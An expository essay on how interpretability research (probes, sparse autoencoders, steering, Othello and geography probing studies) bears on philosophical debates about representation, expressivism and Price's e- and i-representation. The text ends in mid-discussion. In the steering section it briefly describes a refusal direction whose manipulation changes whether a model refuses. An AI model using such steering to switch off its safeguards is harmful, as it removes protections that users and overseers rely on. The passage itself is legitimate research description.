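# Internal representations in neural networks and pragmatist doubts about representation

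## Features inside networks and the dispute about assertion

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often report finding a *feature* for some concept inside a network, such as the colour green or the plural, and they say that the feature represents the concept. Philosophers of language have been arguing about the verb "represents" for much longer. Most people would agree that the sentence "grass is green" represents the world as being a certain way. Global expressivists accept this as ordinary talk, but they deny that representation has a basic role in explaining what this or any other sentence means.

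The claim that a certain language model has a feature for green might be true because some part of the network becomes active whenever the text concerns green things. It might also be true because switching that part off stops the model from producing "green" when a user asks about the colour of grass. One of these can hold without the other, and understanding how requires some knowledge of how the network works.

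### From text to activations

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights, which training adjusts. For a language model, the main training task is to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Given "To be or not to", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "be". To produce a paragraph, the program repeatedly appends a likely token and runs the network on the longer text. Chatbot developers then train the model further on sample conversations and people's rankings of its replies. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against concluding that such a system can only predict tokens. That conclusion overlooks the later training and mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does.

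Between the text that goes in and the prediction that comes out there are only numbers. The network starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, and at this stage "bank" gets the same list beside a river as it does on a high street. The layers then revise the list in the light of the context. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens; in "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the numbers for "it" can come to reflect the word "class". A component called a multi-layer perceptron then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts work by adding to a running total, so that after layer $\ell$ the list is

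$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting list and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what attention and the perceptron contribute at layer $k$. The list of numbers at one layer for one position is an *activation*. From the final layer's activation the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

### Features as directions

The numbers in an activation are not labelled. Some of these numbers, or "neurons", respond to one recognizable thing, as when a neuron is high for text about green things and near zero otherwise. Many others are active for several apparently unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, give this as the reason researchers moved from single neurons to combinations of them.

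An activation $h$ with $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a direction $\phi$ in that space gives each number a fixed weight, which can be negative. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives $\phi^\top h$, which measures how far $h$ lies along the direction. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a concept can correspond to such a direction. The sum is then large when the concept is present, and adding more of $\phi$ to the activation pushes the model's output towards the concept. The weak form of the hypothesis covers only some concepts, while the strong form covers all of them and treats every activation as roughly a linear combination of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$.

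A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, and a language model with a few thousand dimensions presumably deals with far more concepts than that. The proposed answer is *superposition*, in which the directions are only *nearly* at right angles. Many more of them then fit, but they interfere with each other somewhat. Superposition would also explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things, since each neuron would contribute to many directions. But Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise without superposition, which remains a hypothesis for large language models.

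They also treat linear directions as an approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have found that a curved surface in activation space describes some concepts better than a line does. "Linear" also covers several distinct claims. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes the claims that a simple classifier can read a concept off an activation, that moving along a direction can change the output, and that activations are sums of such directions.

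Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers sometimes use "feature" for a component inside the network and sometimes for the property of the input, such as a curve in a picture, that the component supposedly represents. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and what it represents the content. It is safest to use "feature" only for the component. "This feature represents green" is then a claim that could be false, and a researcher's label for the feature is only a guess at its content.

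### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Researchers who already know which concept they are looking for can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. To look for grammatical number, they would collect activations for phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", label each subject as singular or plural, and train the classifier on these examples. If it does well on new phrases, the activations carry information about number. A powerful enough classifier can succeed by memorising, so careful researchers also train the probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

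A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. To find that out, researchers have to alter the information and see whether the network's behavior changes. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, after which the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

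When researchers do not know in advance what to look for, they often use a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, smaller network whose job is to rebuild the first network's activations out of a large stock of directions, using only a few of them at a time. An encoder $E$ turns the activation $h$ into a long list $z$ that says how much of each direction to use, and a decoder $D$ turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$. Training minimises

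$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad z = E(h).$$

The first term is the error in the copy. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that push. Afterwards a person or another language model reads the passages on which an entry is highest and names the entry. One entry might be active on "investment bank" and another on "river bank".

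The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of online papers from the AI company Anthropic, shows how quickly this work grew. Anthropic's researchers studied superposition in toy networks in September 2022, extracted features from a one-layer language model in October 2023, and by May 2024 had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. In the Sonnet paper, reissued as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), they call features and superposition a pragmatically useful theory but admit that it has had little testing. The names given to features are also not always reliable. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that stays inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. And when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features reappear.

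*Steering* tests how a direction affects a network's output. While the network runs, researchers replace the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the standard example, Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over requests that it refused and subtracted the average over requests that it complied with. Changing activations along the resulting direction strongly affects whether the model refuses. This is good evidence that the direction has a causal influence, but refusal may also depend on other structures, and an intervention can sometimes produce the expected behaviour by a route that the network does not normally use.

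In a small experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner examined two features that were both active when a model received the question "What is the color of grass?" The features were almost identical by the usual tests. Both were most active on passages of computer code about the colour green, and both directly raised the probability of "green" words in the output. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the other left that answer unchanged, but changed the answer to a question about green's hex value (the code web pages use for a colour) from the code for green to the code for blue.

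The model has at least two features that are active on green text, and they feed into different later parts of the network. The researchers also tested how well the usual descriptions distinguish such features. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature had an effect on a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On their scale, 0 is perfect and a random ordering would average 0.5. Given only the passages that activated each feature most, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the output words that each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. These results show that what activates a feature can be a poor guide to what it does, but not that labels are generally worthless, since the groups were hard cases by design.

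Some doubt that directions stand for concepts at all. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that they reflect how a model distributes probability over its possible answers, and that a concept label fits a direction only to the extent that it matches that distribution.

### What an assertion is, and what might explain it

The model answered a question with "green", and philosophers of language study such answers. To assert something is to put it forward as true. Someone who asserts that grass is green takes on a commitment that someone who is joking or asking a question does not. "Lying is wrong" works in much the same way on the surface. People call it true or false, give reasons for it, draw conclusions from it and contradict each other about it.

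*Representationalism* is the view that relations between words and the world explain what sentences such as "grass is green" mean. "Grass" refers to grass, "green" picks out a colour, and the sentence is true if grass has that colour. If "lying is wrong" works the same way, "wrong" must also pick out a property, and many philosophers have found it hard to say where that property would be in the world science describes.

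Moral expressivists start from the state of mind a speaker expresses and use it to explain the meaning of words like "wrong". As Stephen Barker describes the standard idea, speakers who make value claims express states such as approval or disapproval, so "Lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of lying. Allan Gibbard, one of the best-known expressivists, points out that the explanation can't identify this state of mind as "believing that lying is wrong", because what it is to believe that is what needs explaining.

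Some early expressivists denied that moral sentences are true, but most now don't. In *Should expressivists go global?*, Simpson (2023) accepts that, in a loose, everyday sense, we can say that "lying is wrong" represents lying as wrong, or that it is true. For Simpson, the question is whether we need notions like representation, reference and truth to explain why "wrong" has its meaning and use, and what makes it the case that a person thinks lying is wrong and not, for instance, merely illegal.

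*Local expressivism* is the view that some vocabularies can be explained without representational notions and others can't. A local expressivist could say that disapproval explains "lying is wrong", but that explaining "grass is green" requires mentioning some relation between the word "green" and green things. Gibbard and Simon Blackburn both make this kind of distinction. Gibbard holds that thought about the natural world is representational in a way that ethical thought is not.

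*Global expressivism* removes the line: no vocabulary needs representational notions in the basic explanation of its meaning and use. Its leading defender is the philosopher Huw Price, and on his view "grass is green" calls for the same kind of inquiry as "lying is wrong". One asks how people use the sentence and what they gain by having such sentences at all. This doesn't turn remarks about grass into outbursts of feeling. Barker defines the global view as holding that all utterances express non-representational states, but Price thinks it unhelpful to restrict the account to psychological states and brings in speakers' circumstances more generally. He also suggests a function for assertion as a whole, roughly that it encourages the members of a community to bring their commitments into useful agreement. Particular vocabularies do more specific jobs underneath that, and signalling conditions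 in the speaker's surroundings may be one of them. (Price in fact separates two notions of representation, one concerned with links to the environment and the other with an item's place among other items.)

Expressivists often also accept *minimalism* about truth, and Price relies heavily on it in his case for global expressivism. Minimalists hold that someone who says "it is true that lying is wrong" says only that lying is wrong. The word "true" is still useful, for example to someone who wants to endorse everything a witness said without repeating it. But minimalists deny that "true" and "refers" name a relation between words and things that could explain why the words mean what they do.

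### States inside and sentences outside

A feature is a state inside a network, whereas an assertion is a public act of using a sentence to put a claim forward for others to accept or reject. When a chatbot prints "Grass is green", features are active inside the network as it produces the sentence. Features and sentences are easy to confuse because people say that both represent something.

Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models can make assertions. Millière and Buckner describe a similar dispute over meaning. Some philosophers think that a model's words inherit their reference from the human writing it learned from, while others think that training on text alone gives the words no connection to things. Researchers can probe and steer features before these disputes are settled, since a feature can affect which word a model produces whether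 or not the output is an assertion.

Findings about networks could still be relevant to expressivism despite this separation, because Simpson's definitions cover thoughts as well as words. A global expressivist therefore needs some account of what goes on inside a thinker.

When researchers say that a feature represents green, do they mean that it varies with the presence of green things, that it plays the same role in reasoning as the concept of green, or both? Do their experiments support what they mean? Does anything they find inside a network count for or against the global expressivist's account of what people are doing when they say that grass is green?

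## Two meanings of "representation": tracking and inferential role

The needle of a fuel gauge represents the amount of fuel in the tank, and the word "seven" represents a number. Most people would accept both statements, but the two cases have little in common. The needle moves as the tank empties, but no word could vary with the number seven, because the number never changes. The meaning of "seven" seems to depend more on how the word relates to other number words. We say it after "six" when we count, and we use it for the sum of three and four.

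Price thinks that philosophers and cognitive scientists use two separate notions of representation, and that it is a mistake to treat them as aspects of one. He calls what the needle does *e-representation* and what the number word does *i-representation*. The letters are easiest to remember as "external" and "internal".

### Gauges and networks

A state e-represents a condition when it varies with that condition or has the function of varying with it. Besides the fuel gauge, Price mentions the barometer, whose reading varies with air pressure, and the many biological states that evolved to vary with something in an animal's surroundings. The condition is usually outside the system, but pain and thirst vary with the state of the animal's own body.

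The "or" in this definition matters. If the needle sticks at "full", it no longer varies with the fuel, so a definition based only on actual variation would imply that it no longer represents the fuel. It is more natural to say that it *mis*represents the fuel, but we can only say that if we know what the needle is for. Function also helps explain why we don't think the needle represents everything it varies with, including the height of the float in the tank and the weight of the car.

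A gauge's designers decided what it is for. In an animal, natural selection has to determine what a system is for, and it doesn't always do so clearly. A frog snaps at flies but also at other small dark things that move past it, so it is unclear whether its visual system tracks flies or small black objects. Price uses this puzzle as an example of the questions that belong to e-representation.

An item i-represents because of its place in a network of other items of the same kind. Price lets the network be causal, computational or inferential, so long as the definition doesn't rely on any relation between the items and the world. In a computational case, a programmer might find a variable called x7 in undocumented tax software. The program subtracts x7 from a person's income before it applies the tax rate, so the programmer concludes that x7 is the tax-free allowance. The word "Tuesday" is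 an inferential case. If today is Tuesday, then yesterday was Monday and tomorrow isn't Friday, and someone who didn't know this would hardly understand the word.

These two examples differ in a way that matters a lot for neural networks. The role of x7 depends on what the program actually does with it, so if a bug makes the software add x7 instead of subtracting it, x7 has a different role. But if a tired person says "It's Tuesday, so tomorrow is Friday", the person has made a mistake, and the role of "Tuesday" stays the same. In this report, an inferential role concerns what it is *correct* to infer, whereas causal and computational roles concern what actually happens. Price need not worry much about the difference, because he only needs a notion of representation that makes no use of word–world relations. Interpretability researchers have more trouble setting it aside, because they can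 observe causes and computations in their experiments but cannot directly observe what is correct.

The same item can represent in both ways. When someone looks out of the window and says "The car is red", the sentence has inferential links to other sentences, and its use also varies with the colour of the car. For Price, all declarative sentences are i-representations, and only some are also e-representations. He drew an earlier version of this distinction in 1994. A "minimal description" was any utterance that could be true or false in the minimalist's undemanding sense, and a "natural description" was one whose function was to signal some condition in the speaker's physical environment. The terms "e-representation" and "i-representation" came later, in several works including Price (2013), *Two expressivist programmes, two bifurcations*.

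In the 1994 version, Price used the distinction to rescue something from the older expressivists, who said that moral judgments don't describe anything. He took their real insight to be that moral judgments are minimal descriptions that people mistake for natural ones. On this view, "grass is green" and "lying is wrong" are equally assertions, but only the first tracks the environment.

Price allows that the two notions may be related. He considers it possible that assertion began as a tool for coordinating commitments that track the environment, and that it inherited some of its general features from this early use. But even if it did, that origin would not explain what all the present uses of assertion have in common.

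### Sellars and the two boxes

Price finds an earlier version of his distinction in the work of the mid-twentieth-century American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who separated two notions of truth. In the everyday sense, Sellars thought, a statement is true if it is correctly assertible by the rules of the language, which he called "semantic assertibility". This sense applies to statements of every sort, including mathematical and moral ones. Sellars called the apparent relation between a true statement and the world a pseudo-relation, and he explained the word "true" by the inferences it supports. For example, if what the witness said is true, and the witness said that the car was green, then the car was green.

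*Picturing*, in Sellars's sense, is a real relation between things in the environment and words considered simply as objects, such as sounds or marks on paper. If someone walks along a row of apples and calls out "red" or "green" at each one, a recording of the calls will match the row, much as a seismograph's trace matches a series of tremors. A scientist could confirm the match without realising that the calls were words. Sellars connected picturing with the way animals represent their surroundings, and he thought that among human statements it applied only to "matter-of-factual" ones. "Seven is prime" and "stealing is wrong" can be true without picturing anything. He wrote that picturing belongs "in quite a different box" from denotation and truth.

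The two boxes also call for different kinds of investigation. People already use the word "true", and Price thinks the natural questions about it are what people do with it and why their language contains it. Picturing is a relation that a scientific theory of language might need to postulate. The theorist is interested in the relation itself, and there is no reason to expect ordinary speakers to have a word for it.

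A researcher who says that a feature represents green seems to be doing something closer to Sellars's second investigation. If so, whether the researcher is right depends on which relation they mean and whether the feature has that relation to green, not on the everyday meaning of "represents".

### Explaining "red" by its use

The word "red" seems to be a hard case for anyone who wants to separate tracking from inferential role. People learn the word by looking at red things and use it to report them, so its meaning may seem to be nothing more than its link to those things.

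In *How pragmatists can be local expressivists*, Michael Williams (2013) takes up this case using ideas he finds in Sellars. What he calls an explanation of meaning in terms of use has three kinds of clauses. *Inferential* clauses cover moves from one sentence to another. For "red", they would include the steps from "it's scarlet" to "it's red" and from "it's red" to "it's coloured", and would rule out calling the same patch both red and green. *Epistemological* clauses cover, roughly, how speakers move into and out of the vocabulary, for instance from seeing a tomato to saying something about it. *Functional* clauses describe what the vocabulary does for its users.

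The red things come in with the epistemological clauses. To master "red" as a word for reporting what one sees, Michael Williams says, a speaker must have a "reliable discriminative reporting disposition". This is a disposition, given suitable conditions and some motive for speaking, to report that something is red only when there is a red thing in view. The condition runs in one direction. In terms of probabilities, it requires

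$$P(\text{red thing in view} \mid \text{report of red}) \approx 1,$$

and it doesn't require the speaker to report every red thing that comes along, which would be exhausting.

A further clause says that a report of this kind normally needs no justification, although other people can challenge it in special circumstances. Sellars's story about John, who works in a tie shop, shows how such a challenge might go. John has learned to call green things green and blue things blue. Then the shop gets electric lighting, and under the new lights he calls a blue tie green. After a customer takes him outside to see the tie in daylight, he learns to say only that a tie *looks* green when he sees it under the lights. As Robert Brandom explains in *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes*, Sellars told the story to show that people have to be able to say how things are before they can say how things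 look. It also illustrates that a reliable disposition is only part of knowing how to use a colour word. John's disposition was fine in daylight, but he had to learn when not to rely on it.

According to the functional clause, reports of red express "reliable discriminative reactions to an environmental circumstance". So this explanation of "red" mentions both red things and a causal link between them and the word. Hasn't Michael Williams conceded that "red" means what it does because it stands in a relation to red things?

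He writes that "'Red' does not refer to red things by virtue of this causal relation". He mentions the relation in one clause of the explanation, as part of what a speaker must be able to do, but he never claims that reference consists in it. Price tests this by replacing the clause about the disposition with "speakers reliably use 'red' to denote red things". This makes the explanation worse because it leaves out what is special to a reporting word. People also use "seven" to denote seven, and that doesn't involve watching for it.

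Price's test shows that "denotes" and "tracks" are not interchangeable in this kind of explanation, but it might not persuade a representationalist, who could say that the explanation really depends on the causal link and that Williams has merely declined to call that link reference. Allan Gibbard, although an expressivist himself, holds that for words about the natural world, to denote something is just to track it.

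Cases in which the disposition and the meaning occur separately are probably better evidence for Williams. Someone who has been blind from birth has no disposition to report red things on sight, but can still use "red" in most other ways. They can know that ripe tomatoes are red, work out that a ripe tomato isn't green, and tell a sighted friend which tin of paint to buy. The case isn't decisive, because a representationalist can reply that their word gets its reference from sighted speakers, who do have the disposition. But it does show that an individual can use the word in reasoning without personally tracking the colour.

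### Saying when and saying that

Expressivists have their own reason to keep causal links separate from meaning. Emotivists, who were early expressivists, think that "That's good" expresses approval, and that people normally say it when they approve of something. On this view, people's words vary with their attitudes. Price calls this a "word–head" relation because the relevant bit of the world is inside the speaker's head.

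In 1998 Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit used this relation against the emotivist. They argued that if "X is good" conventionally indicates that the speaker approves of X, then it is equivalent to "I approve of X". But "I approve of X" is a report about the speaker, which is true if the speaker does approve. Emotivism would then be a roundabout version of *subjectivism*, the view that moral claims describe the speaker's attitudes, and few people find that plausible. If Ann says "Hunting is good" and Bob says "No, it isn't", Bob is disagreeing with Ann about hunting, even though he may be sure that she approves of it.

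This argument works just as well against everybody else. People normally say "Grass is green" when they believe that grass is green, so by the same reasoning the sentence would be equivalent to "I believe that grass is green". But people normally say that second sentence when they believe that they believe that grass is green, so it would be equivalent to "I believe that I believe that grass is green", and so on without end. This regress shows that the argument contains a mistake, and the mistake isn't specific to ethics.

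According to Price, the argument confuses *when* we say something with *what* we say. Since 1983 he has called this the difference between "saying when" and "saying that". People say "Grass is green" when they have a certain belief, but what they say is that grass is green. Similarly, people who say "That's good" when they approve of something are saying that it's good.

A global expressivist wants to connect the two in only one direction, explaining what people say by when they appropriately say it or by what they are doing in saying it. This leaves the expressivist with a lot to do, because the explanation has to get from facts about use to a content without making the content a description of those facts. The same requirement explains why Price is so strict about "red". If an emotivist mustn't treat the link between "good" and approval as the meaning of "good", Price sees no reason to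 let anyone treat the link between "red" and red things as the meaning of "red".

One could object that the cases aren't parallel. Identifying what a word refers to with what it tracks gives an absurd result for "good", which would then refer to the speaker's approval, but the right result for "red", which nearly everybody agrees refers to the colour red. Price would answer that getting the right result for "red" isn't enough to justify the identification. We can say that "red" refers to red and that "good" refers to goodness, and if the second statement is acceptable without tracking, the first may be too.

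### Trying the notions on five cases

A thermometer is a very good example of tracking. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature, as the manufacturer designed it to. On its own, a thermometer isn't part of any network of representations. But someone could connect it to a heating system that compares the reading with a chosen setting and switches on the boiler when the reading is lower. The reading would then have a small causal role alongside the setting, which is much the same kind of item. This might be enough for the most permissive version of i-representation.

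Responding reliably to something wouldn't be enough for representation in Brandom's view. He puts thermostats in the same class as land mines because both meet this very low bar. Even a lump of iron responds differently to different environments, since it rusts in some and not in others. The case suggests that causal i-representation requires very little. A neural network has an enormous number of connected parts, so nearly everything in it will have some causal role, and saying so tells us very little until someone specifies the role.

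Brandom's own example is a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red, in just the circumstances in which a person would. The parrot and the person share a reliable disposition to respond to red things, and they may not differ in e-representation. But the person treats "red" as following from "scarlet", as implying "coloured" and as excluding "green", and the parrot does none of this. A listener can draw conclusions from the parrot's squawk, as a pilot can from an altimeter, but it is the listener or the pilot who makes the inference.

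This is why Brandom, following Sellars, describes observation as the product of two abilities. An observer needs a reliable disposition to respond to things and also needs to respond by applying a concept, which for Brandom means making a claim that can serve as a reason and may itself need reasons. He spells this out in terms of the commitments that speakers take on and their entitlement to them. A person who sees a tomato and says "That's red" usually hasn't inferred it from anything, so the report is non-inferential in that sense, but its meaning still depends on what follows from it and what would count against it. Brandom concludes that there could not be a language made up only of observation reports. Teaching the parrot "green", "blue" and forty other labels would add to its responses without giving it any concepts.

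The parrot may not be quite as limited as this. A well-trained bird that knows both labels will never call the same apple red and green, so its responses do exclude each other in practice. Brandom needs the difference between never producing two responses together and treating them as incompatible, for example by withdrawing one because of the other. That difference seems real in people, but it is harder to say how to recognise it in something that can't discuss its own mistakes. The imaginary parrot is an easy case because we assume it has no other mental activity.

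With number words the situation reverses. "Seven is prime" has many inferential connections. For example, it implies that seven chairs can't be arranged in equal rows, except in a single row or in rows of one chair each. But it doesn't vary with anything, because seven is prime whatever happens. "There are seven eggs in the box" is different, since a careful person will say it when the box contains seven eggs and stop saying it when that number changes. So one should ask whether a particular sentence tracks something, rather than whether the word "seven" does. The word has the same place among the numerals in both sentences, but only the second sentence has a condition to track.

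"Probably" has a fairly clear inferential role, but it is harder to say what it tracks. "It will probably rain" rules out "It probably won't rain" and gives people a reason to take an umbrella, but it doesn't imply that it will rain. A good forecaster says it when the pressure is falling, so in that setting it varies with the weather. But people also say "probably" about elections, football matches and whether they left the oven on, and no single condition in the environment goes with all of these uses. In each case the speaker is fairly confident, so the word is related to the speaker's state of mind. But knowing when people say a word isn't the same as knowing what they mean by it. Someone who answers "No, it probably won't" is disagreeing about the rain, not denying that the speaker feels confident. A philosopher who believes in objective chances could still say that "probably" tracks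 those, which would raise the question of whether such chances can cause anyone to say anything.

"Kindness is good" certainly i-represents. If kindness is good and reading to a sick friend is kind, then there is something good about reading to a sick friend, and people can dispute any step of this argument. For an expressivist, the sentence doesn't track a property of goodness in the environment. But it may well vary with the speaker's approval, and Price allows e-representations of conditions inside the body, such as thirst. His definition therefore has a small problem, because it seems to imply that "Kindness is good" e-represents the speaker's approval.

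If variation alone were enough for e-representation, "Kindness is good" would e-represent approval. The natural way to avoid this result is to require that an e-representation have the function of varying with what it represents. Thirst has the function of varying with the body's need for water, whereas moral talk presumably has some other function, such as bringing people's attitudes into line. But then whether moral talk counts as e-representation depends on what it is for, which is not easy to establish. In any case, an expressivist could accept that "Kindness is good" tracks approval, but not that the sentence is therefore *about* approval.

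### If a feature represents green

Suppose researchers find a feature in a language model and label it "green". If they mean that it e-represents green, they are predicting that its activation varies with green and not just with things that usually accompany green. It should be active for a passage about limes or emeralds that never uses the word, and probably for the French word "vert". It should be inactive when a passage mentions a Mr Green or a friend who is green with envy. A feature that fails these tests may be tracking the letters "green", or plants.

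The one-way condition in Michael Williams's account gives us two things to measure, whether a feature is active only when the text concerns green and whether it is active whenever the text concerns green. A feature might be active only on texts about green and still miss many of them, just as the feature for words beginning with S stays inactive on "short". Whether such a feature represents green or only part of green depends on how much variation the researchers claimed it tracks.

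A version of the frog problem also arises for a model that receives only text. The feature could be tracking certain words, whether a passage is about green things, or, through the people who wrote the passages, the green things themselves. These usually occur together in the training text, so a researcher may have to appeal to the feature's function to choose between them. Training is the obvious candidate for the source of that function, because it adjusts the network according to how well it predicts. A feature with such a function could also misfire. If it activated on a passage about a blue car, the model should be more likely to make mistakes involving green. A feature that nothing else in the network uses could still vary with green, but it would be hard to argue that training had given it the function of tracking green.

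The prediction is different if the researchers mean that the feature has the causal or computational role of a concept of green. They should look at what activates the feature and what it changes. "Emerald" should activate it, and it should make "coloured" more likely and "red" less likely as descriptions of the same thing. Suppressing it should affect the model's answers about grass, traffic lights and mixing blue and yellow paint. If only one of these answers changes, the feature has a narrower role than its label suggests. This seems to be true of the two green features in Anthropic's notes, which are active on much the same text but affect different answers. Perhaps neither has the role of the concept, and several features share that role.

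An inferential role requires still more. The model would have to treat "the leaf is green" as a reason to accept that the leaf is coloured and to reject that it is red all over, and it should withdraw the claim on learning that the leaf was white and lit by a green lamp. Researchers can test whether the model's sentences follow this pattern, and whether altering the feature disturbs the whole pattern or just the word "green". But suppose the altered model says that grass is red and also that it is the colour of emeralds. To call this an inferential failure rather than just a different causal role, the researchers need some standard by which the model has made a mistake.

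## Whether internal features track the world

Tracking is easier to test than inferential role, because an experimenter can start by measuring how two things vary together. In the weakest sense, a state of a network tracks a condition if knowing the state improves one's guess about the condition. The *mutual information* between a state $Z$ and a condition $Y$ measures how much it helps:

$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z,y} p(z,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}.$$

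The fraction compares how often a value of the state occurs with a value of the condition to how often this would happen by chance. If the state and the condition are independent, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the state carries no information about the condition.

Researchers can rarely calculate directly how much information an activation carries about a property, because an activation contains thousands of numbers. They usually train a probe instead. A *linear probe* predicts the property from a single direction in activation space. For example, it might classify an input as green whenever $w^\top h + b$ is above zero, where $h$ is the activation and training has set the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The probe's score is evidence that the activation carries information about the property only if it beats the best guess possible without the activations.

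A probe's high accuracy can be weak evidence of what a network represents. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 passages are about green things. A probe that labels every passage "not green" is right 90% of the time without using any information from the network. Now suppose that one of the network's states is active only on passages about plants, which include 80 of the green passages and 20 of the others. A probe that labels a passage "green" whenever this state is active gets 960 passages right. The state does carry information about green, about 0.26 bits out of a possible 0.47. But it detects plants, so it would be active for a red maple and inactive for an emerald. The probe's 96% accuracy would not reveal this.

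### A board game inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for internal features that track the world in a setting where they knew the world's exact state. They trained a small transformer on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip opposing discs trapped in a line. Each token named a square. The network was given no picture of the board, no rules, and no list of which squares were adjacent.

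After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It wasn't just repeating games it had seen, since a second network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square as empty, black or white. The list of moves already determines the answer, so the information was in the input from the start. They wanted to know whether the network had put it into a form that a probe could easily read. Always guessing "empty" is wrong for 47% of squares. Probes trained on an untrained network with random weights were wrong for only about 26%, so an accuracy of 74% would have been no evidence of learning. On the trained network, linear probes did little better, with an error rate of about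 20% at best, but slightly more complex probes reduced it to 1.7%.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had done so badly. The network's activations distinguish the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent. Since the players take turns, a black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so no fixed direction corresponds to "black". A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for colours. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher tested for the wrong property, even when a closely related one is easy to read.

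Both teams also edited the activations and found that the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, so these states affect what the network predicts. But Nanda and colleagues noticed that, from about the middle of the game, the network often arrived at the correct legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. They suggest that simpler methods are enough late in the game, when few empty squares are left and most are legal moves.

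In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding and consider this much stronger evidence than that from earlier experiments.

### Places, dates and the words around them

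In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for something like a map of the Earth, a much larger domain than Othello's 64-square board. They gave nearly 40,000 place names to existing Llama-2 models, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same with the names of about 37,500 historical figures, predicting year of death, and with four smaller collections, including places in New York City.

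They scored the probes with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the average every time scores 0, and anything worse is negative. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes scored 0.91 on places around the world and 0.84 on years of death, but only 0.36 on New York.

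Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the geography might be in their probe rather than in the network. If the network had a separate feature for each country and none for location, the probe could still learn during training to match the feature for Peru with Peru's latitude, and would then put every Peruvian town in the middle of Peru. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, which would be 0.5 for random predictions. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the network had learned the geography itself.

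Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that predicting every place to be at its country's average coordinates scores 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude. This is better than any of the Llama-2 probes, so a score of 0.91 doesn't require a map.

He also ran the same kind of probe on *static word vectors*, lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word tends to appear with. Each word has one fixed vector, and no network processed the name before he applied the probe. In another comparison, he used vectors for Wikipedia articles, which are different for "Paris" in France and "Paris" in Texas. The table gives his results for the places and people that had an article vector.

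| What the probe reads | Latitude ($R^2$) | Longitude ($R^2$) | Median error for places | Year of death ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Word statistics can locate a town because places in the same region share a language, a currency and a climate, which shape how people write about them. Names of places further east, for example, had vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising". Static vectors also identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of short stories that never named the emotion, compared with 8% for uniform random guessing.

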